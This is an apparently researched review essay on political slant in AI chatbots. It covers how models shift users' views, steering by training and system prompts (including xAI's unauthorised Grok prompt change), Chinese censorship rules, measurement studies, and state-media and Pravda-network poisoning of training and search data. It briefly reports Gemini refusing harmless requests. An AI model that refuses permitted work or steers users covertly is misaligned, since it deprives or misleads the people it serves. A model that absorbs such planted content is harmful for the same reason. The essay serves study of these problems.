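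But a list is also easy to skim, while the suggestions appeared mid-sentence, when the person was deciding what to say. About 30% of the people with suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. If so, people can be affected without copying the words. People in the earlier experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them, and resistance among such people would, if anything, hide this effect. Williams-Ceci is less definite, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could just mean that the average still shifted when they were counted.

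The value study offers a little evidence on wording, because participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own chats even though they wrote it after the chat had ended. None of these studies separated the effect of wording from the effect of writing, which would require showing everyone the same suggestions as they type and letting only some people accept them.

### When does moving a user count as informing?

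A model that explains something well should sometimes change people's minds, and there is nothing obviously wrong with that. In the opinion task, the neutral chatbot made participants from both parties more supportive of the liberal topics, perhaps because they learned what a law such as the Lacey Act does.

The slanted versions are harder to defend. Users were randomly assigned to the liberal or conservative version, so the two groups were similar, yet they came away with different opinions about the same topic. A full account would presumably have led both groups to roughly the same opinion, so at least one version must have steered its users away from that opinion, even if everything it told them was true.

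This argument doesn't work when all the models move people in the same direction. When GPT-4o had no assigned position, it may have moved people toward feminism by telling them things they hadn't known, or by leaving out points on the other side. Either would produce the same change on the scale. Telling the two apart requires an independent idea of what views good information would lead people to hold.

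*DeliberationBench* takes this from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Pollsters ask the participants for their opinions before and after. The study covered 65 proposals from four of these polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This pattern did not appear among people who had chatted about travel.

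This is encouraging for the six models, but one clear difference was that the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations did not narrow it at all. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models are more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell users what they want to hear.

They also give reasons to be cautious about the standard itself. The experts who choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll can't be completely neutral. A model might have important information that the briefing left out, and departing from the poll would then be an improvement. A model could also use poor arguments and still move people in the same direction as the poll. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

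Simon distinguishes methods of persuasion that give people reasons they can inspect from methods that bypass their reasoning. The slanted writing assistant does badly by that standard. It gave reasons, and a writer could look up the Eighth Amendment, but most writers believed they were seeing a balanced selection, so they had little cause to look for the arguments it never suggested.

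## How do developers and governments set a model's political slant?

A developer can steer a model in training, through its system prompt, or by filtering its finished answers. Governments can influence a model's slant by regulating developers or by setting terms for the models they buy. A few incidents have a public record of what somebody changed and why. More often, the only evidence is that models from different companies or countries answer the same question differently, which can happen without anyone intending it.

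### Training data and post-training

Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to find political choices in it. In China, however, the rules for selecting the data are public. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Those categories include political offences such as inciting subversion, so a developer that complies will probably train on text that lacks much of the criticism of the government. A state can also influence models it doesn't control by filling the web with its own media.

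Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find the stage at which national slant appears. They compared versions of seven small open models from before and after post-training. The models came from American, French and Chinese developers. They gave each version short accounts of a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' order and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that any tendency to pick the first country named would cancel out.

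Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral on China, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, even though it had learned mainly from Chinese text. After post-training, Qwen favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

The result for Qwen is striking, but Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. With seven models, a split at least as uneven as six to one would also occur by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also say they can't rule out that a model picks up an attitude in pretraining that shows only once post-training has taught it to answer questions.

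Developers can give a model a political slant in post-training without intending to. Raters in Hangzhou and raters in California will differ on what counts as a reasonable answer about Taiwan, and models trained on their ratings will reflect that difference even if no manager gave instructions about Taiwan.

Google chose a goal for Gemini's image generation and got a political result it hadn't wanted. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of historical figures got images that included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want one. It had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had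 also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

### Guidelines and system prompts

Some developers publish the guidelines they train toward, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, that would stop a model from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. The later version presented in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* instead told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be objective by default, while still giving critical feedback and exploring any perspective on request.

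In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models and write their own system prompts. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency as well as human agency, because it reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better answers, but an outsider can check a political answer more easily against a specific rule than against a value.

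The best-documented case of steering by system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the murder of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within hours.

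The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*) and had bypassed its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

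xAI never named the person responsible. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide story as real, but models often invent such details, so this is poor evidence of the actual wording. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for biased political answers in February.

If xAI's account is right, a single employee changed the political output of a widely used chatbot overnight, with no retraining. People noticed because the clumsy instruction made Grok bring up South Africa even in unrelated conversations. Fisher and colleagues found that many users fail to recognise a chatbot's slant, so an instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South Africa could have lasted much longer. Publishing prompts makes such tampering riskier, though readers have to trust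 that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Filters and the Chinese rules

A filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, or changes or removes the answer after the model has written it. When the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Sometimes the app began to answer a sensitive question, then replaced the text with a suggestion to talk about something else.

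Because DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download, journalists at Wired could run it outside the company's app. When they did, the deletions stopped, but some answers still followed the Chinese government's line. DeepSeek's answers therefore reflected at least two layers of control, a filter in the app and a slant in the model itself, and downloading the model avoids only the filter.

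The 2024 technical standard helps explain why Chinese models give slanted answers about politics instead of just refusing to answer. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail the second test, so developers have to teach the model acceptable answers to pass both. In this case the steering is deliberate because the law requires it, regardless of what the developer's staff think.

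### How researchers measure slant

Many models tend to agree with whatever statement they see, so when researchers measure slant with a political questionnaire, the result depends on the wording of the questions. To address this, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, used a method from survey research and asked every question in two opposite forms. For example, one statement was that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it. The opposite version swapped "preserve" and "undermine".

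They scored answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). A model that agrees with both statements gets +1 for the first and −1 for the second, which average to zero. If it agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, it gets +1 for each, so its average is +1. This correction mattered for Mistral's model, which agreed with statements more than any other in the study but had an almost exactly neutral average.

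The team asked five Chinese models, five American models and Mistral's about seven topics, in English and Mandarin. The updated study covers recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.3. The table gives the average scores.

| Topic | US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 |
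| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 |

All five Chinese models leaned toward China overall, with DeepSeek furthest at −1.19, while the American models' scores fell on both sides of zero. The gap was widest on questions of sovereignty, where Chinese law is strictest, and nearly disappeared on the role of the dollar. That pattern fits deliberate control better than a general bias toward the home country. But Guey and colleagues tested only one model per developer, so they can't separate the effect of nationality from other differences between the companies, and they describe the link as an association.

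The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country. Every model gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. In Portuguese, the shift was only 0.12 points. The Mandarin shift is probably a side effect of what Mandarin text on the web contains, since American developers are unlikely to have intended their models to favor China only in Mandarin.

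How researchers count refusals also affects the result. Guey and colleagues counted them as neutral, along with answers that took no side. ByteDance's model refused or took no side 58% of the time. When the team counted only its other answers, the model scored −1.70, well beyond DeepSeek's overall score.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) asked 19 models to tell the user about each of 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. This method is closer to how people use chatbots than asking for opinions is, and it gives the model no reason to guard its answer. A weakness is that a model with a slant may rate its own slanted praise as neutral.

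The largest differences were unsurprising. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty.

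The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence, which supports a weaker claim that the developer's region and the language of the prompt are both associated with predictable differences in models' responses. They compared countries and companies, but they didn't measure any creator's beliefs or try to identify causes. They also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, which would be an odd grouping if models closely mirrored their makers' politics.

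The regional pattern did not appear on a different task. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on United Nations resolutions with the voting records of the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were all further from the United States than from any of the other four. DeepSeek was closest to France. The paper suggests that models respond to the humanitarian and cooperative language of the resolutions and tend not to reject it. A pointed question about Taiwan lacks such language, so the same model can be close to China's positions on one test and to France's on another.

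### The developers' own tests

Developers usually test whether a model treats both political sides alike. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test built on pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Republican policy and one for an essay supporting the Democratic alternative. A model then judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

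A month earlier, OpenAI had reported results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. Its models stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral and showed bias more often when it was charged. The company estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, so it is not the rate for political questions.

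Outsiders have reported much less flattering results. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning view 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only the right-leaning view.

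These models are newer than the ones in the companies' tests, and a second-hand summary omits the wording of the Post's questions. Still, both kinds of result could be true, because a model can write an equally good essay for either party on request and lean left when a user asks an open question. Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar contrast between models' answers to a policy survey and their answers to real users' questions. The companies' tests are a fair check on whether users of both parties get the same service, but they provide little evidence of which way a model leans when nobody has specified a side. Each company also chose its own definition of even-handedness.

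### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has also begun to define political neutrality for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order requires models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's only example of dogma comes from one side of politics, which is an unpromising start for a neutrality rule. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's memo on how to apply the order, restates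 the principle without the example.

In practice, Vought's memo mostly requires disclosure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo bans no particular model. Agencies had until March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules. Vendors must hand over basic documents about the model and give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

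The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first drafted terms that banned "partisan or ideological judgments". An industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI objected that models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones. The weaker final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time.

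Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what that phrase meant and worried that it could become a way to reject content officials dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued a memo with template contract language and told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. The GSA still has to take its clause through formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

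These terms are much weaker than China's because they cover only what the government buys and don't list approved answers. But they are vague, and a company that doesn't know what counts as ideological has a reason to avoid whatever the current administration complains about. If it doesn't maintain a separate model for federal customers, private users will get the same cautious answers. This is a prediction based on incentives, and so far there is no public case of a developer changing a model's answers because of the clause.

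Buyl and colleagues oppose enforcing neutrality for much the same reason, arguing that nobody can define it well enough to prevent political abuse. They would rather make developers disclose the design choices that affect a model's slant. Some of what agencies can now request would serve that purpose, especially the system prompts and the changes made for foreign governments. But vendors give this information to the agency buying the model, and Vought's memo doesn't require anyone to publish it.

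## How can a state shape models that it does not control?

American companies train their models partly on text from the open web, and governments write or edit a good deal of that text. In May 2026, Waight and colleagues published six linked studies in *Nature*, arguing that state control of the media already affects the answers of ChatGPT and Claude through their training data. They traced this influence in China from government scripts to training data to models' answers, then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. By their own account, none of the six studies is decisive alone, but each addresses a gap left by the one before it.

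### State text in the training data

The team started with two collections of state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, printed on the central government's orders. Members of the team had traced these articles to government scripts in earlier research. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying "Xi Jinping Thought". The technology company Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

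OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the team searched CulturaX, a public training set with about 189 million web documents in Chinese. It comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that is one of the main sources of training data for language models. The researchers scored each document from 0 to 1 based on the five-word sequences it shared with the state articles, and treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two 500-word pages that shared one passage of about 100 words would score roughly 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

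About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents that a model could learn from, or 1.64%, contained wording that matched a state article. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that named political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer that blocked every official site would therefore collect most of this text anyway. But most matches are shared passages rather than reprinted articles, and Waight and colleagues think that much of the overlap is standard political language that has spread across the Chinese web.

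According to the paper, the 1.64% is about 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share of documents. The comparison is a little unfair to Wikipedia, because the team found the state text by its wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text by its wording too, the ratio fell to 12. State text is still far more common, but the researchers repeat the larger ratio in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for general readers in Good Authority.

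CulturaX shows what text is available, but OpenAI or Anthropic might have filtered out the state media. Models memorise a small part of their training data and can sometimes reproduce it, so the team tested them with the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and checked whether each model completed the phrase almost word for word.

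The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did no better on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, such as the disclaimer that an article represents only its author's views. These percentages don't measure how much of the training data is state media, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was especially likely to have memorised, and models can reproduce very little of their training data (about 1%, according to earlier research on one open model).

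A model might also complete a slogan by guessing, since official language is formulaic. But when Waight and colleagues measured how predictable the phrases were, the state phrases were harder to guess than the others. A model could also have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it. The team therefore tested three-sentence passages, picked at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which would be hard to do unless the articles, or at least long extracts from them, were in their training data. However, a model can memorise a text without repeating its opinions in other answers.

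### Does the text change a model's answers?

The ideal experiment would train two large commercial models, one with state media in its data and one without. Nobody outside the companies can do that, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news. They trained a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained a third on random Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated text.

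The two comparison sets rule out different explanations. If any Chinese text makes a model friendlier to the Chinese government, the copy given the web pages should change as much as the copy given the scripts. If any news from a controlled press has that effect, the copy given the unscripted articles should also change that much.

The team then gave all three copies the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions, and asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. Choosing the copy's answer 50% of the time would mean no change.

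After training on only 6,400 pieces of scripted news, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but had a smaller effect. The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, though some of the shifts were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on the web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that China's system is a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

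The effect was largest when the team asked questions in Chinese. It carried over strongly to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less strongly to English and other languages with different scripts.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data, so the whole causal argument depends on it, but it has weaknesses. Text that comes last in training affects a model more, and the researchers trained Llama on the state media last, whereas commercial models are trained on such text mixed in with everything else. The researchers also matched articles by topic only coarsely, using categories as broad as business and finance. If the scripted articles covered national leaders more than the unscripted ones in the same category did, that could explain part of the difference.

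Post-training in Chinese instead of English shrank the effect somewhat, so companies that post-train in many languages may already be removing part of it. The main result held up in a newer Llama model.

Another weakness has the opposite effect and makes the comparison understate the state's influence. The random web pages came from an internet where censors had already deleted much criticism, so the copy trained on them had also learned from text the state had shaped. The comparison therefore measures only what the state adds by scripting the news, without counting the effect of deleting other people's writing.

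Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured China only after post-training. This seems to conflict with the Llama experiment, but they asked about clashes between two countries, while the Llama questions were about China's leaders and institutions, where state wording is most common. Pretraining may teach a model to describe the National People's Congress in the state's words without teaching it to side with China in a dispute over an aircraft.

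### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state media as Llama did, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In a preregistered test, the team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. The questions about other countries served as a control, because a clumsy translation could have revealed an answer's original language or changed its tone.

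The team then had models judge the answers, which let them test many more questions. The answer originally written in Chinese was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap, so the problem doesn't seem to disappear as models improve. Models are not ideal judges of their own company's answers, but correcting the results with human ratings changed them very little.

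These figures are all relative, so an answer in Chinese may still criticise the party, only less than the English one does. R1, a model from DeepSeek, which has to follow Chinese law, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions in both languages. Direct regulation seems to have a much stronger effect than indirect influence.

Guey and colleagues also found that models lean further toward China in Mandarin, so the language gap is fairly well established. Its cause is less certain. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, even when no official has told them what to write. A model might also adapt its answers to the likely reader.

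When asked about other countries in Chinese, several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for the US or the UK. This fits the state media explanation better than patriotism, which wouldn't obviously make Chinese writers kinder to Kim Jong Un, because a state press has diplomatic reasons to favour him. It doesn't prove that explanation, since readers of the state press may have come to share its views and repeat them in their own words. In that case the state would still have influenced the model, but through people's opinions.

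The team repeated the comparison with political questions from ordinary people, which are less tidy than those researchers write. They took 822 prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT through a free research site, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

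WildChat also suggests how such answers reach people. The team estimates that 1.7% of its Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and only 29 asked for information or an opinion. Someone who wants an essay on the party's achievements may not mind a favourable slant, but other people then read the essay. The writer's own views may shift too, since arguing a case under their own name seemed to change people's attitudes in the experiments with writing assistants.

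### Beyond China

China has an unusually large and well-organised propaganda system, so the results from there might not apply elsewhere. For the last study, Waight and colleagues needed countries whose own media supply most of the text in their language. That ruled out Spanish-speaking countries, because models learn Spanish from text produced in about twenty countries with very different presses. The team chose 37 countries other than China that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Their press freedom ranges from that of Sweden and Estonia, which is among the highest, to that of Vietnam, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan.

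The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. The less free a country's press was, according to an index from Reporters Without Borders, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, while the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language. Waight and colleagues link this to research suggesting that competing news outlets print more negative news because readers want it.

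A correlation across 37 countries could have many causes. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, and a model that writes Turkmen badly may give bland, polite answers. The team tested for this by asking the models about the US and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so the models were not just more positive about everything in those languages. The original result also held when the team changed the comparison language from English to Spanish and when it used other measures of press freedom.

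The judge had to choose which answer was more favourable to the country, and some of the questions were about opposition politicians. An answer can be favourable to Vietnam without being favourable to its government, so "pro-government" is partly the researchers' interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable, since more than 60% of the questions concerned institutions such as courts, parliaments and elections.

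Waight and colleagues name two main limits of their work. Their collections capture only some of the state's direct interventions in the press and almost none of the indirect ones, so they probably undercount state influence in the training data. Their experiments also can't show how GPT-4o would have answered if it had never been trained on state-controlled text. They argue that the influence of state media control on training data best explains the results of their six studies taken together. That seems right for China, where they have evidence for every step. For the other 37 countries they have evidence only for the last step, so attributing the results there to training data is an extrapolation.

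The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare online and mostly confined to one country. Institutions other than censoring governments can meet these conditions too. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health authorities also influence models.

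### Do newer models still do it?

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had essentially retired the models it tested. The team therefore reran the tests of commercial models and published the results on a website alongside the paper. The new tests covered memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the audit of many countries. Good Authority reports that the findings "hold steady". With GPT-5.5, the less open a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power.

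The rerun improved on the original in one respect. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project site, a panel of six models from different developers judged most of the answers, so a company's model was no longer the only judge of answers from its own model family.

Other changes make the new figures harder to compare with the old. The paper had treated a refusal like any other answer, but *Cross-National Audit* explains that the rerun left out every question a model refused in either language. This hardly affects the result for GPT-5.5, which refused only 2.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, and if it refused mainly the awkward questions, its remaining answers poorly represent how it treats the subject. *Memorization Evidence* describes how the memorisation test also needed new instructions, because some models, notably Gemini, had begun to comment on the Chinese phrases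 in English instead of completing them.

So the pattern in the answers holds for current models, but the experimental evidence for its cause still comes from two small Llama models. A developer could remove the pattern without addressing its cause, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues point out that the English data would still carry whatever influence powerful institutions have on it.

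### The Pravda network

The researchers think the influence they found was an unintended side effect of propaganda that governments wrote for human readers. But a state could also publish text aimed at the models, and it wouldn't have to wait for the next round of training, because many chatbots search the web as they answer.

Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* audits how seven models answer questions about Iran in Persian. Its findings suggest that search results can matter more than the choice of model, since the answers nearly converged when all seven models received the same results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whether each model declined to respond, followed the Iranian state's account, balanced it or challenged it. Gazzetta acknowledges that it had no second human scorer, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

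The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts their output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 6,000 a day that year, later rising to as many as 23,000.

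Hardly anyone seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The small audience fits this theory, but it would also make sense if a contractor were paid for each article regardless of how many people read it.

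In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the tactic was working. It had asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's statement, which Meduza (2025) quotes, refers to data that chatbots retrieve, meaning pages they find by searching, though many accounts of the report describe the sites as part of the models' training data. The difference matters because a company can drop a site from its search results in a day but can't easily remove a text from a model already trained on it.

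Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025, working from Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in Copilot, but most of these warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

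Every citation of a Pravda site answered a narrow question about details that mainstream news had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known false claims produced no such citations. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds only unreliable ones. They criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing the full list, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

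The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had spread, while the later study included some that fact-checkers had widely debunked. The companies also had almost seven weeks to react to NewsGuard's report before the second test. The 5% is also a rough figure, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions.

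The paper's title also overstates the contrast between data voids and grooming. A propagandist who wanted to reach chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, and one who invents a story both creates a void and fills it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that voids can be artificial. Their results do show that few users are likely to see this material, because a chatbot looks for an obscure claim only when someone asks about it. UTS (2025) published an informal retest in November that used some of NewsGuard's questions and found no Pravda sites.

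Both studies tested chatbots that can search the web, so neither can show whether the network has affected what models learn in training. If Waight and colleagues are right about the conditions for influence, English is a poor target because the network's articles compete with an enormous amount of other reporting. A smaller language with few independent news sites would be more vulnerable. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their reassuring result may not hold for such languages.

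### Campaigns and chatbots

Political campaigns have become interested in the same route because voters use it. A July 2026 New York Times story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), describes a woman in Los Angeles County who asked Claude for help with a ballot that listed dozens of local contests.

About six months before the November 2026 midterms, the news site NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists from both parties and found that most had given little thought to what chatbots tell voters. One exception was American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates and had started publishing its findings in a form that chatbots can find more easily. People in the business call this answer-engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation, the older practice of getting a page to the top of Google's results. Two analysts from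 Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign had built a tool that records what chatbots say about candidates and which sources they use. AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation.

In June 2026, Run for Something, a group that recruits progressive candidates, launched a similar tool called CampSight, which also recommends changes to a candidate's website. CampSight's case study was about Tom Steyer, a billionaire who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. According to a NOTUS report in Stocktonia, chatbots had ranked him sixth among candidates on affordability for working people, often citing Reddit threads alongside established news outlets.

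The report says those answers contributed to his defeat, but the case study can't show that. The chatbots may only have reflected what Californians already thought of a billionaire who campaigned on the cost of living. He also finished well above the rank they gave him. Run for Something has a product to promote, too. One candidate who used it said his social media views had soared, but that is little evidence of whether chatbots describe him differently. A fair test would be to change the websites of randomly chosen candidates and compare the chatbots' answers about them with those about the other candidates.

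The group's observations about sources are more useful. For a while, chatbots that it asked about the US Senate race in Mississippi did not list the Democrat. Amanda Litman, one of its founders, blamed a lack of well-organised information online rather than censorship, which makes this an example of a data void with no propagandist involved.

Run for Something also found that chatbots often left out newspapers with paywalls and news companies that had sued AI developers. Waight and colleagues had worried about the same imbalance in training data. State media seldom charge readers and don't depend on sales, while many independent newspapers need paying readers, and some block the programs that collect text for AI companies. These choices make commercial sense for each newspaper, but as more newspapers make them, a larger share of free text comes from governments.

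## Why has influence on models been studied less than influence by them?

Waight and colleagues begin their *Nature* paper by citing ten studies of how persuasive language models are, then say there is little evidence of who or what influences the models. One of the ten is an experiment in which Fisher and colleagues had people talk with slanted chatbots. Fisher and colleagues describe the opposite gap, writing that researchers have documented slant in models well but know less about how it affects people's decisions.

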